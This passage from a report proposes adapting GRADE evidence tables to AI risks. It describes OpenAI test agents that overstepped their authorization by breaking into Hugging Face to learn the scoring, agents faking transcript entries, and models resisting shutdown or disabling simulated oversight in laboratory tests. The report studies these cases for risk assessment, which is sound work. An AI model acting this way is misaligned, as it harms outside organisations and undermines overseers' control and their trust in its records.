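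The records have several weaknesses. The investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which made errors. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Agents had faked some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI supplied the data, could redact non-public information, and excluded the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure from the investigation.

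These weaknesses make the details less certain. For example, METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. But the break-in itself is not in serious doubt, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The incident also contains a comparison that GRADE could rate. Before July, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The ratio per task is

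(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other. Nobody assigned difficulty at random, so the rating would start at low, but raters might raise it because the effect is so large. The row would support a claim about what provokes agents to break rules, which is useful to people who design tests, but it would not show how often agents break into other companies.

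### The three claims in GRADE's columns

| Column | Models disobeyed shutdown instructions in tests | Agents acted outside their authorization on real systems | A future system escapes control with catastrophic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (studies) | 13 models (1 main test) | About 700 agents (1 incident) | None |
| Risk without AI | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Risk with AI | 0% to 72% in the three most capable models, after a first instruction to comply | Empty | Empty |
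| Relative effect | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Difference per 1,000 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Certainty if raters treat the evidence as case reports | Very low | Very low | No evidence to rate |
| Certainty of the claim as worded | High | High | Not rated |

As with the cyberattack tests, there is no meaningful figure to enter for the risk without AI. The 700 agents in the incident recruited one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched would therefore not give a sound figure for the risk with AI.

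GRADE usually gives case reports a very low rating because a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway. That doubt doesn't apply to an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Rating the evidence for it "very low" would suggest that researchers are unsure whether it happened. The same label would also appear on a well-documented event and on a forecast about systems nobody has built, and readers might dismiss both as speculation.

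The high ratings apply only to the claims as worded. If an author changes "some models have disobeyed" to "AI models disobey", the claim becomes one about frequency, and the results for most of the 13 models provide little support for it.

The forecast leaves the rating empty as well as the effect size, because a rating needs a specific claim, such as "the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is above 1%", and a body of evidence about it. The absence of any catastrophe so far gives little reassurance, because it is informative only if past systems could have caused one. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities and that agents reliably failed at longer tasks.

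The July incident has made that assessment partly out of date, since hundreds of agents coordinated an attack over several days. It still does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July, after its security monitoring raised an alert.

### A table for findings in words

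GRADE has a companion system for evidence without effect sizes, GRADE-CERQual, which rates findings from reviews of qualitative research such as interview studies. Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, define confidence as the extent to which a finding reasonably represents the phenomenon of interest. This definition does not require a comparison group.

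The Summary of Qualitative Findings table has a sentence for each finding, the studies behind it, a level of confidence and an explanation. A fuller evidence profile adds a column for each of four components:

- Methodological limitations are flaws in how researchers carried out the studies.
- Coherence is how well the data fit the finding.
- Adequacy is whether the data are rich and plentiful enough.
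- Relevance is how closely the studies match the setting in the question.

Reviewers rate their concerns about each component as none or very minor, minor, moderate or serious. They then choose an overall level from GRADE's usual four. In *Retention in trials*, a review of why people drop out of medical trials, the reviewers started with high confidence in every finding and lowered it where they had concerns.

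Lewin and colleagues give the example of a finding, based on 15 studies in 10 countries, that women around the world reported physical force by health workers during childbirth. The reviewers had moderate concerns about methods and minor ones about relevance, but still rated their confidence in the finding as high. They didn't deduct a level for each concern because the data were plentiful and fitted the finding well. The rating means that women do report such violence, but doesn't indicate how many experience it.

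Transcripts and messages from AI agents resemble qualitative data, so CERQual's table suits the two existence claims. CERQual is meant for findings from a review of several studies, but the Hugging Face row is based on only one event. The table below uses CERQual's columns and adds a claim about motive to show how the coherence column works.

| Finding | Methodological limitations | Coherence | Adequacy | Relevance | Confidence |
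|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In laboratory tests, some leading models avoided shutdown after instructions to accept it | Minor | None or very minor | Minor: mostly one model and one kind of task | None or very minor | High |
| Agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorization | Minor: AI did much of the analysis | None or very minor | None or very minor: one event, with extensive records | None or very minor | High |
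| Models avoid shutdown because they want to survive | Moderate: the tests can't isolate this motive | Serious: confusion about instructions explains much of the behaviour | Moderate | Moderate: artificial scenarios | Very low |

Lewin and colleagues criticise the finding "Women reported being beaten by health workers" because it gives too little detail to understand the situation. "AI resists shutdown" has the same fault, since it omits the laboratory, the instruction and that only some models resisted. They also advise against unnecessary detail about place, because such detail can make a general finding look local. For AI, the model's name often belongs in the row, since models responded so differently to the same instruction.

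### A table for judging whether a hazard exists

Assessing the catastrophic claim requires a way to combine indirect evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency developed a table for doing this in its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that assesses whether chemicals harm people. Human studies are often scarce because researchers can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, so assessors also use animal studies and mechanistic evidence, such as whether a chemical damages DNA in cells.

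An IRIS evidence profile lists human, animal and mechanistic evidence one below another. For the human and animal studies, assessors list the main results and the reasons for more or less certainty. They then rate each body of studies as robust, moderate, slight or indeterminate, or as compelling evidence of no effect. The mechanistic evidence helps them decide whether the results in animals apply to people. Finally, they conclude that the evidence demonstrates, indicates or suggests a hazard, is inadequate, or strongly supports no effect.

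The conclusion is about whether a chemical can cause harm under some conditions of exposure. In a separate step, assessors estimate how much harm a given dose causes, so the hazard table needs no overall effect size. The table also has different labels for a lack of evidence and evidence of safety. In a GRADE table, readers have to combine the effect and certainty columns to tell these apart.

The version below replaces human studies with incidents, animal studies with laboratory tests, and mechanistic evidence with evidence about training and goals.

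| Evidence | Main findings | Reasons for more certainty | Reasons for less certainty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Agents evaded isolation and attacked another company | Real systems; hundreds of agents coordinated for days | OpenAI regained control; safeguards were reduced; no catastrophe | Slight |
| Laboratory tests | Some models resisted shutdown or disabled simulated oversight | Several kinds of test | Clear instructions removed most shutdown resistance; nothing serious was at stake | Slight |
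| Training and goals | Cheating grew more common during one training run, which reinforced it; avoiding shutdown helps with many goals | Observed behaviour partly fits the theory | An AI's goals may include obeying people | Makes parts of the path plausible |
| Overall | | | | Suggests a hazard, but is not enough to conclude that one exists |

The theory in the third row is called instrumental convergence. A system that is switched off can't finish its task, so avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that this does not by itself show that a system would cause a catastrophe. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation can conflict with some of them. A catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals a system might have, so the argument for catastrophe needs further assumptions about which goals the system has and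 how it weighs them.

In the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic defends the theory. He expects a system to work out the value of staying switched on each time it receives a task, even if it has no lasting urge to survive, and he doubts that developers can forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replies that the worst cases become fairly manageable if people can set a system's goals and limits in plain language. So the disagreement is mostly about whether instructions will still override this kind of reasoning in more capable systems.

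The July incident is some indirect evidence for the critic. The agents had clear instructions about the permitted method and worked hard to get around them, but nobody saw them refuse an instruction to shut down.

Another weakness of the borrowed table is that it relies on a presumption about relevance. EPA assessors normally presume that harm in animals is relevant to people unless evidence suggests otherwise. The AI equivalent would be to presume that the failures of 2026 models are relevant to far more capable systems. Thorstad objects to this step because none of the shutdown tests involved significant harm. A rater who rejects the presumption would probably change the overall judgement from "suggests" to "inadequate", so an explanation below the table should state it.

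### Low certainty as a reason to wait

Any of these labels could slow regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some risks. It describes how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries funded biased science and used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

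Politicians have made similar arguments about AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, partly because there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind it was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. These politicians could easily have quoted a table with "very low" beside catastrophic loss of control to support their position.

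Past safety can be a poor guide to rare disasters. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine flights without a disaster do not rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight at the usual 95% confidence level. People who took those flights as proof of safety were relying on very little evidence, and the cell for that evidence in a summary table would have been almost empty.

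They also argue that companies influence which evidence exists. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. OpenAI was much more open about its agents' hack of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts 37 pages in the company's technical account and 91 in the outside analysis. If certainty depends on documentation, the open company gets a row with "high" certainty of misconduct, while a secretive competitor gets an empty one. METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

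The two international reports describe the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The United Nations report mentions only the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. The version by Bengio and colleagues is fairer to people who ask for more evidence. Some of them, such as Bommasani and colleagues (2024), apply their high standard only to policies that are hard to reverse, so it doesn't rule out policies that are easier to reverse.

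Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study AI risks, so that a lack of evidence becomes a reason to collect some. An empty cell could support their argument by showing what nobody has measured, but only if readers don't mistake it for a zero.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE's defenders can reply that a low rating was not meant to decide what to do, since Schünemann and colleagues allow strong recommendations even when certainty is very low. Two of the five situations in which GRADE allows this are relevant here. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment that might save a patient in a life-threatening emergency. It may also strongly reject an option with modest, well-established benefits if weak evidence suggests it could cause catastrophic harm.

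The second situation resembles some decisions about AI. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to let developers run cybersecurity tests on poorly isolated agents. Weaker isolation saves some money and effort, but it might contribute to a catastrophe. The regulator could firmly prohibit such tests without waiting for better evidence, and the July incident has shown that less extreme harm is possible.

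A ban on developing more capable AI is a harder case because people might give up large benefits, so GRADE's condition of modest benefits may not hold. Technical measures can also have serious drawbacks, and Thorstad argues that some proposed solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a model's performance. The strength of a recommendation therefore depends on benefits and drawbacks that don't appear in a row about loss of control.

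A reader who has only the table can't learn any of this. Summary-of-findings tables have no column for recommendations. The two versions below show what better wording could achieve.

| Version | Outcome | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard row | Catastrophic loss of control | Not estimable | Very low |
| Redrafted row | A future AI system escapes human control with catastrophic results | No such event so far; past systems probably lacked the ability, so this gives little reassurance | Evidence suggests a hazard; its probability is unknown |

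An official could easily read the standard row as "very low risk". The redrafted row makes that mistake less likely, although nobody has tested it on readers. It still does not cover whether to act, how firmly or at what cost.

A recommendation could appear below the table, but the international reports exclude recommendations. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the United Nations panel has a mandate not to be "policy-prescriptive". In medicine, guideline panels make the recommendations. For loss of control, a government would need to give that job to a separate body and print its advice where readers of the table will see it.

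## One table for all four risks, and the rules it needs

The grid below shows how well the evidence on each of the four risks fills the cells of a summary-of-findings row. Loss of control has two columns, one for a break-in that has happened and one for a catastrophe that hasn't, because these are very different claims. "Filled" means researchers have the information the cell requires, and "substitute" means they have something related to it.

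| Cell | Laboratory trial | Young workers' jobs | Cyberattack tests | Loss of control: past events | Loss of control: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Substitute: laboratory tasks for an attack | Filled | Substitute: a simulated network for a real one | Filled | Filled |
| Participants and studies | Filled | Filled | Substitute: attempts for people | Substitute: models and agents for people | Empty |
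| Risk without AI | Filled | Substitute: less exposed jobs | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Risk with AI | Filled | Substitute: exposed jobs, whether or not anyone there uses AI | Substitute: successes per attempt | Substitute: rates from shutdown tests | Empty |
| Relative effect | Filled | Substitute: a gap that may have other causes | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Difference per 1,000 | Filled | Substitute: jobs missing from an assumed trend | Empty | Empty | Empty |
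| Certainty | Filled | Filled | Filled | Substitute: confidence in a finding stated in words | Substitute: a judgement on whether a hazard exists |

Of the 35 cells, 12 are filled, 12 have a substitute and 11 are empty. Half of the filled cells belong to the laboratory trial.

The type of claim explains this pattern better than the subject does. Experimental comparisons fit the standard table, and the tutoring experiment in Türkiye would fit just as well as the laboratory trial does. Non-randomized comparisons also fit if the studies roughly agree. If the studies conflict, as they do over jobs, the table needs a narrative row.

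Success rates and existence claims need a modified table. For a success rate, authors can drop the baseline and both effect columns and describe the test conditions instead. For an existence claim, they can replace the effect with a sentence and rate how well the records support the claim.

Forecasts of catastrophe are better left in prose, because they depend on a chain of assumptions about the goals and abilities of future systems. So is a developer's conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold, when that conclusion depends on weighing one weakness against another. The table can still include a row for each that refers readers to the text.

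The most serious outcomes have the fewest entries in the table. A reader drawn to the fullest row would spend the least time on catastrophe and the most on an experiment in which nine novices finished their tasks.

### A specimen page

The page below is an illustration of how an AI risk report could present all four cases, and no panel has approved its ratings. It has seven rows, which is Cochrane's limit, and three levels of seriousness:

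- Indirect: no harm in itself, but possibly a step towards harm.
- Serious: harm to people or organisations, below the catastrophic level.
- Catastrophic: at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the threshold that Parry and colleagues used in their question about disease outbreaks.

**ILLUSTRATION: Evidence on four AI risks**

| Outcome | Type of claim | Model and date tested | Result | Certainty | Seriousness if true | What would change the rating |
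|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices complete three core laboratory tasks | Comparison, randomized | Models of mid-2025 | 14 fewer completions per 1,000 novices (50 fewer to 107 more) | Moderate that AI added less than 15 percentage points (a) | Indirect | A trial of current models with at least 250 people per group |
| AI helps someone carry out a large biological attack | Forecast | None | No study | Not rated | Catastrophic | A sound estimate of the risk without AI, and of how far laboratory skill raises it |
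| AI reduces young workers' employment in exposed jobs | Comparison, not randomized | No single model; US data to June 2026, Danish data to December 2024 | US: 19% below keeping pace with other jobs. Denmark: no faster decline where employers encouraged chatbots | Very low that AI is the cause (b) | Serious | A study of AI use and remote work at the same firms |
| A model completes a simulated attack on an undefended network | Success rate, no comparison | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts, or 60% (26% to 88%) | High that it can; moderate that it succeeds more than a fifth of the time | Indirect | More attempts, for the success rate |
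| A model takes over a well-defended real network | Existence | None | No test on a real network | Not rated | Serious | Tests with active defenders, or a documented incident |
| AI agents act outside their authorization on real systems | Existence | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | High that it happened; frequency unknown | Serious | Proof that the records are wrong |
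| A future system escapes human control with catastrophic results | Forecast | None | No such event; past systems probably lacked the ability | Evidence suggests a hazard; probability unknown (c) | Catastrophic | Shutdown tests of more capable models with more at stake |

Notes:

- (a) Certainty about models of late 2026 is low or very low, and they probably help more.
- (b) The rating concerns the cause, not whether the gap exists.
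- (c) Dissent: a rater who doubts that today's failures are relevant to far more capable systems would enter "inadequate evidence".
- Expiry: six months after publication for rows that depend on a model's abilities.

The page leaves out the risk ratio and has no separate columns for participants or studies. Every row should have an evidence profile where readers can find those details.

The GRADE Working Group lists criteria people should meet before saying they used GRADE, so the page needs a different name and a note that it borrows GRADE's four levels of certainty.

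### The added columns

The model and date column keeps readers from applying an old result to a new product. If the first row listed only "AI", readers couldn't tell how old the models in the laboratory trial were. For employment, the column gives the last month of data instead, because no single model is responsible.

The "type of claim" column shows what each rating is about. Without it, a reader who ranked the rows by certainty would put the Hugging Face break-in above a randomized trial and might conclude that researchers understand rogue agents better than they understand novices in laboratories. The break-in's "high" rating means only that the break-in occurred, while the trial's "moderate" rating concerns the size of an effect, which is much harder to establish.

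The last column makes an old idea in GRADE more specific. Earlier descriptions of the system, such as the one in *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), linked certainty to whether future research was likely to change the result. Here, raters name that research. This gives funders a list of useful studies and makes it harder for raters to explain away an unwelcome result, because they have already said what would change their minds.

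The seriousness column also has a basis in GRADE. Review teams already rank outcomes by importance, but the finished table doesn't show the ranking. In the 2010 trial with Cochrane staff, only 53% of people given the table could say which outcomes were important.

### Low certainty and low risk

The seriousness column is meant to keep officials from reading "very low" certainty as "very low risk". Risk depends on how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so very low certainty is compatible with a large risk, a small one or none.

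The column puts the severity of the outcome next to its certainty. "Probability unknown" followed by "catastrophic" is hard to read as reassurance, and should lead readers to ask whether there is a precaution that takes few resources. The first row has the opposite combination, with evidence among the best on the page but an outcome that does no harm in itself.

A reader may take "catastrophic" in this column as a prediction, which is why the heading includes "if true". Readers used to risk matrices, which combine likelihood and severity into one score, may also try to multiply the two columns. That would be a mistake, because certainty levels are not probabilities.

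Anyone can also imagine a catastrophe and demand a row for it. The limit of seven rows helps, and the panel should write down how each catastrophic outcome could happen before giving it a row. Everyone could then see if the path to harm was vague, even if the panel kept the row.

### Fixing the rows before the results

The panel should choose the outcomes, rate their seriousness and set the thresholds before it sees the results, as medical reviewers do when they write a protocol. An AI report therefore needs a row for biological attacks even if no one has data for it. In that case, the cell should read "no study", because a reader may take a blank for a zero.

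Thresholds are just as important. A panel that chose its threshold after the laboratory trial could get a reassuring "moderate" rating by setting it at a gain of 15 percentage points, or a less reassuring rating by setting it at 5.

Panels will sometimes have to change their protocols because the subject moves fast. Few panels writing a protocol in 2025 would have listed hundreds of agents coordinating an attack through a message board as an outcome. They should be able to add it later, with the date and the reason. Mai and colleagues logged eight amendments to the protocol for their review of AI routing. In one, they reclassified a comparison of 20 approaches as exploratory, so readers know not to treat it as a planned test.

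### Independent raters and dissent

Developers should supply the evidence on their models but not rate it. Anthropic may well be right that its model lacked CB-2 capabilities, but it was about to sell the model when it reached that conclusion. Raters should not work for or be paid by the developer whose model they are rating, and the page should list their names and interests.

Complete independence from the industry is harder to achieve. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that scientists seek agreement at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. He acknowledges that companies fund much of the conference and are well represented among its leaders and attendees. He suggests managing this with rules like those the conference already uses for conflicts of interest in peer review. Similar rules could let experts with industry ties serve on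 a panel but exclude them from rows about their own employer or its close rivals.

Independent raters also need access to the evidence, some of which is dangerous or commercially sensitive. They could see it in confidence and say on the page that they did, as STREAM proposes for sensitive test details.

They will still disagree, and the standard GRADE table has no place to record it. A published rating of "low" could mean everyone chose "low" or that the panel split between "moderate" and "very low". Bommasani describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, handles this. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms linked to a likelihood scale. The report may describe alternative interpretations, and dissenting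 comments from authors or reviewers accompany it.

An AI risk page has less room, but one line is enough to record a dissent. It should give the dissenter's rating and the reason for it, as in note (c). Without the reason, officials learn only that experts disagree, which they probably already knew.

### How far raters agree

The case for printing dissent is stronger if raters often disagree, and several teams have measured how well raters agree. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters, it was 0.84 in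 one group and 0.79 in the other.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The rise from two raters to four closely follows a standard formula for the reliability of an average:

reliability of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater. A value of 0.49 gives 0.66, 0.74 and 0.79 for two, three and four raters, and a value of 0.565 gives 0.72, 0.80 and 0.84. All six match the published figures. The study therefore seems to have measured the reliability of the average of several ratings, and a single rater's reliability would be only about 0.5.

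That is close to the better of two results from real reviews. Hartling and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers rate the evidence in three reviews from their own centre. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants) and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fracture. In the third review, on shoulder injuries, one rater gave every outcome the same rating, so kappa was undefined, but the pair agreed on 58% of outcomes.

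Kappa for precision was about 0.2 in all three reviews, because the raters often had no agreed threshold for an important effect and had no single confidence interval to judge when the studies hadn't been pooled. They also struggled to rate the risk of bias in non-randomized studies. Much of the evidence on AI risk is also non-randomized, unpooled and without agreed thresholds, so agreement on the page above would probably be closer to the hip-fracture result than to 0.72.

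Some of Hartling and colleagues' raters also thought that any evidence deserved at least "low", and that "very low" was for outcomes with no evidence. Others disagreed. This is why the specimen page has "not rated" as a separate label.

More recent work gives a similar range. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who had attended a course on the subject rated four reviews that each compared several treatments. Their agreement when using GRADE ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, and median times ranged from 160 to 481 minutes per set of treatments. In a follow-up survey, *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (Battain, Lamiani and colleagues, 2026), these raters considered GRADE transparent but long and open to subjectivity. They found CINeMA, a partly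 automated alternative, quicker but less transparent.

Three raters per row would be a sensible compromise. In Mustafa and colleagues' data, a third rater adds 0.08 to reliability and a fourth only 0.04 or 0.05. The raters should submit their ratings separately before discussing them, and the page should record the spread. Mustafa and colleagues found that having pairs agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability, so discussion can't replace the extra raters. Three raters who share an assumption about future AI may still agree perfectly and be wrong.

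### An expiry date

Some medical reviewers run living reviews, which they update as new studies appear. AI reports need similar updates, and each row needs a date after which readers should stop relying on it if nobody has updated it.

Six months is a reasonable limit for a row about a model's abilities. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in six months and 3.3 to 8 in a year. A new model might make a row obsolete sooner, so its release should also trigger a check.

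How long a row stays current depends on the kind of claim it contains. The row recording that agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needs changing only if the records prove wrong. The laboratory result will remain true of mid-2025 models, but it becomes weaker evidence about current ones each month, so its row has an expiry date. After that date, the page should keep the result, mark it as expired and remove any rating for current models.

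When the table needs updating, staff can enter a new success rate or payroll figure at once, with a note on any change of method. Raters should reconsider the certainty rating if the event in the last column has happened or the new result crosses a threshold. Only the panel should change an outcome, a threshold or a level of seriousness, and it should publish its reason.

### Software that proposes ratings

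Software that applies human-written rules already works well on a narrow set of tasks. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) used this method for 374 treatment comparisons in two living reviews. Two people rated how directly each study addressed the question, and software combined those ratings with others to suggest a certainty level. The suggestion matched the reviewers' final rating in every comparison with a single study and in 96% of the rest.

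Those 292 single-study comparisons were easier to rate, since they had no other studies to be inconsistent with. The reviewers also saw the software's suggestion before they decided, which probably brought their ratings closer to it and to each other. The result usefully shows that people rarely object to the rules, but an independent test would have hidden the suggestion.

The GRADE Working Group is developing a similar official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool applies decision rules for each reason to lower a rating and leaves a human in charge. The team is testing a first version and will revise it before seeking the group's formal approval. The team plans to add generative AI later.

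GRADErater is meant for reviews that compare the effects of two or more treatments. Of the four cases, only the laboratory trial closely resembles such a comparison. For the other three, the tool's main lesson is to write down rules in advance. An AI panel could specify, for instance, that a test on a network without defenders is always rated down by at least one level when it is used to support a claim about real networks.

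*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026), written by the head of another project to automate GRADE ratings, lists choices that reviewers must make themselves, including the source of the baseline risk, the threshold for each outcome and whether to pool with fixed or random effects. Two of these choices, the baseline for disease outbreaks and the pooling method for employment, greatly changed the AI estimates.

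Machine learning is least accurate at rating the problems that need the most judgement in AI risk evidence, including indirectness, which affects nearly every row of the specimen page. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) trained a system on 13,440 ratings from Cochrane reviews. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for indirectness, inconsistency and publication bias. Those three problems are rarer in Cochrane's tables, so the system had fewer examples to learn from.

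Newer language models may do better, but asking one for a rating is risky. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 models to grade the evidence behind medical claims, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical method applied to the models' internal activity did 25 to 27 percentage points better, so that activity contained information about the evidence that was missing from the stated grades. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and all ran locally, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

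*GUIDE* (2026) describes a more cautious system for medical guidelines, in which two AI agents rate the evidence separately and human experts decide when the ratings differ. The system misses mistakes that both agents make, because matching ratings don't alert the experts. In AI risk assessment, a model also should not rate evidence about itself or its developer's other products, because it would have a conflict of interest. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Hugging Face transcripts came close to such a conflict.

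*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) is formal guidance from Cochrane and three similar organisations. It holds the human authors responsible for a review even when they use AI.

Software that proposes ratings would also save less time than it may seem. Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes for an experienced reviewer to rate one outcome. Three raters could therefore each rate seven rows in about ten and a half hours of combined work, although unfamiliar AI evidence would take longer. They say a whole systematic review can take 1,000 hours or more, so software that finds new studies and extracts their numbers would save far more time.

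### A trial with officials

Whether the page helps officials is a question for an experiment. The participants should be people who brief ministers or legislators, from several countries and without specialist knowledge of AI. Chance would assign each of them to one of three versions:

- a prose briefing
- the specimen page without its seriousness column
- the full specimen page

A professional editor should write the prose briefing, because a poorly written one would bias the comparison in the table's favor. The briefing should contain every number, rating, level of seriousness and note on the full page. The middle group is there to isolate the effect of the seriousness column.

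Everyone would answer the same questions with the text in front of them.

| Subject | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | What is the best estimate of AI's effect on completions per 1,000 novices? | 14 fewer |
| Size | Does the laboratory result rule out an increase? | No |
| Certainty | What does "very low" refer to in the finding on jobs? | Whether AI is the cause, not whether the gap exists |
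| Seriousness | Which outcomes would be catastrophic if they occurred? | A large biological attack and loss of control |
| Certainty and seriousness | How likely is a catastrophic loss of control, according to the text? | The text gives no probability |

The researchers should register the last question in advance as the main one and compare answers from the full page with answers from the prose. They should count "unlikely" and "likely" as separate errors, because the seriousness column could simply move people from the first error to the second, replacing false reassurance with false alarm. The middle group would have no column that answers the fourth question, so its score there would show how well officials judge severity by themselves.

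If half of those who read the prose answer the main question correctly, the trial needs 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If 28% drop out, as in the 2023 trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 130 people per group, or 390 in all. At the 2016 trial's response rate, that would take at least 1,350 invitations, and busy officials may be less willing to take part than clinicians.

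A decision task is harder to score, because reasonable officials can disagree about what to do. One solution is to vary the severity of the possible harm and see whether the advice changes. Each group would use the same format as before, but would read about an invented industrial chemical so that opinions about AI couldn't influence the advice. The evidence that the chemical causes harm would have very low certainty in every version. For half of each group the possible harm would be a mild rash, and for the other half it would be thousands of deaths. Participants would then advise a minister to do nothing, require a cheap precaution or ban the chemical.

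Officials who understand that low certainty isn't low risk should recommend the precaution more often when the possible harm is deadly. Those who confuse the two will give much the same advice whether or not the harm is deadly. The researchers would compare how much the advice differs between the two cases under each format. The middle group's results would show whether naming the harm is enough without a column that grades it.

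With 93 people per group, this part of the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference between formats, around 40 percentage points. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about four times as many people. The team should therefore treat the results of the decision task as preliminary and choose the format using the questions on understanding, unless the decision task shows a very large difference.

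The same officials should answer a few questions again a week later without the text, since a minister may ask about a risk long after the briefing. The trial should also record how satisfied they are, but that should not decide the outcome. The page's designers should not run the trial, and they should say beforehand which results would persuade them to drop the seriousness column or go back to prose.
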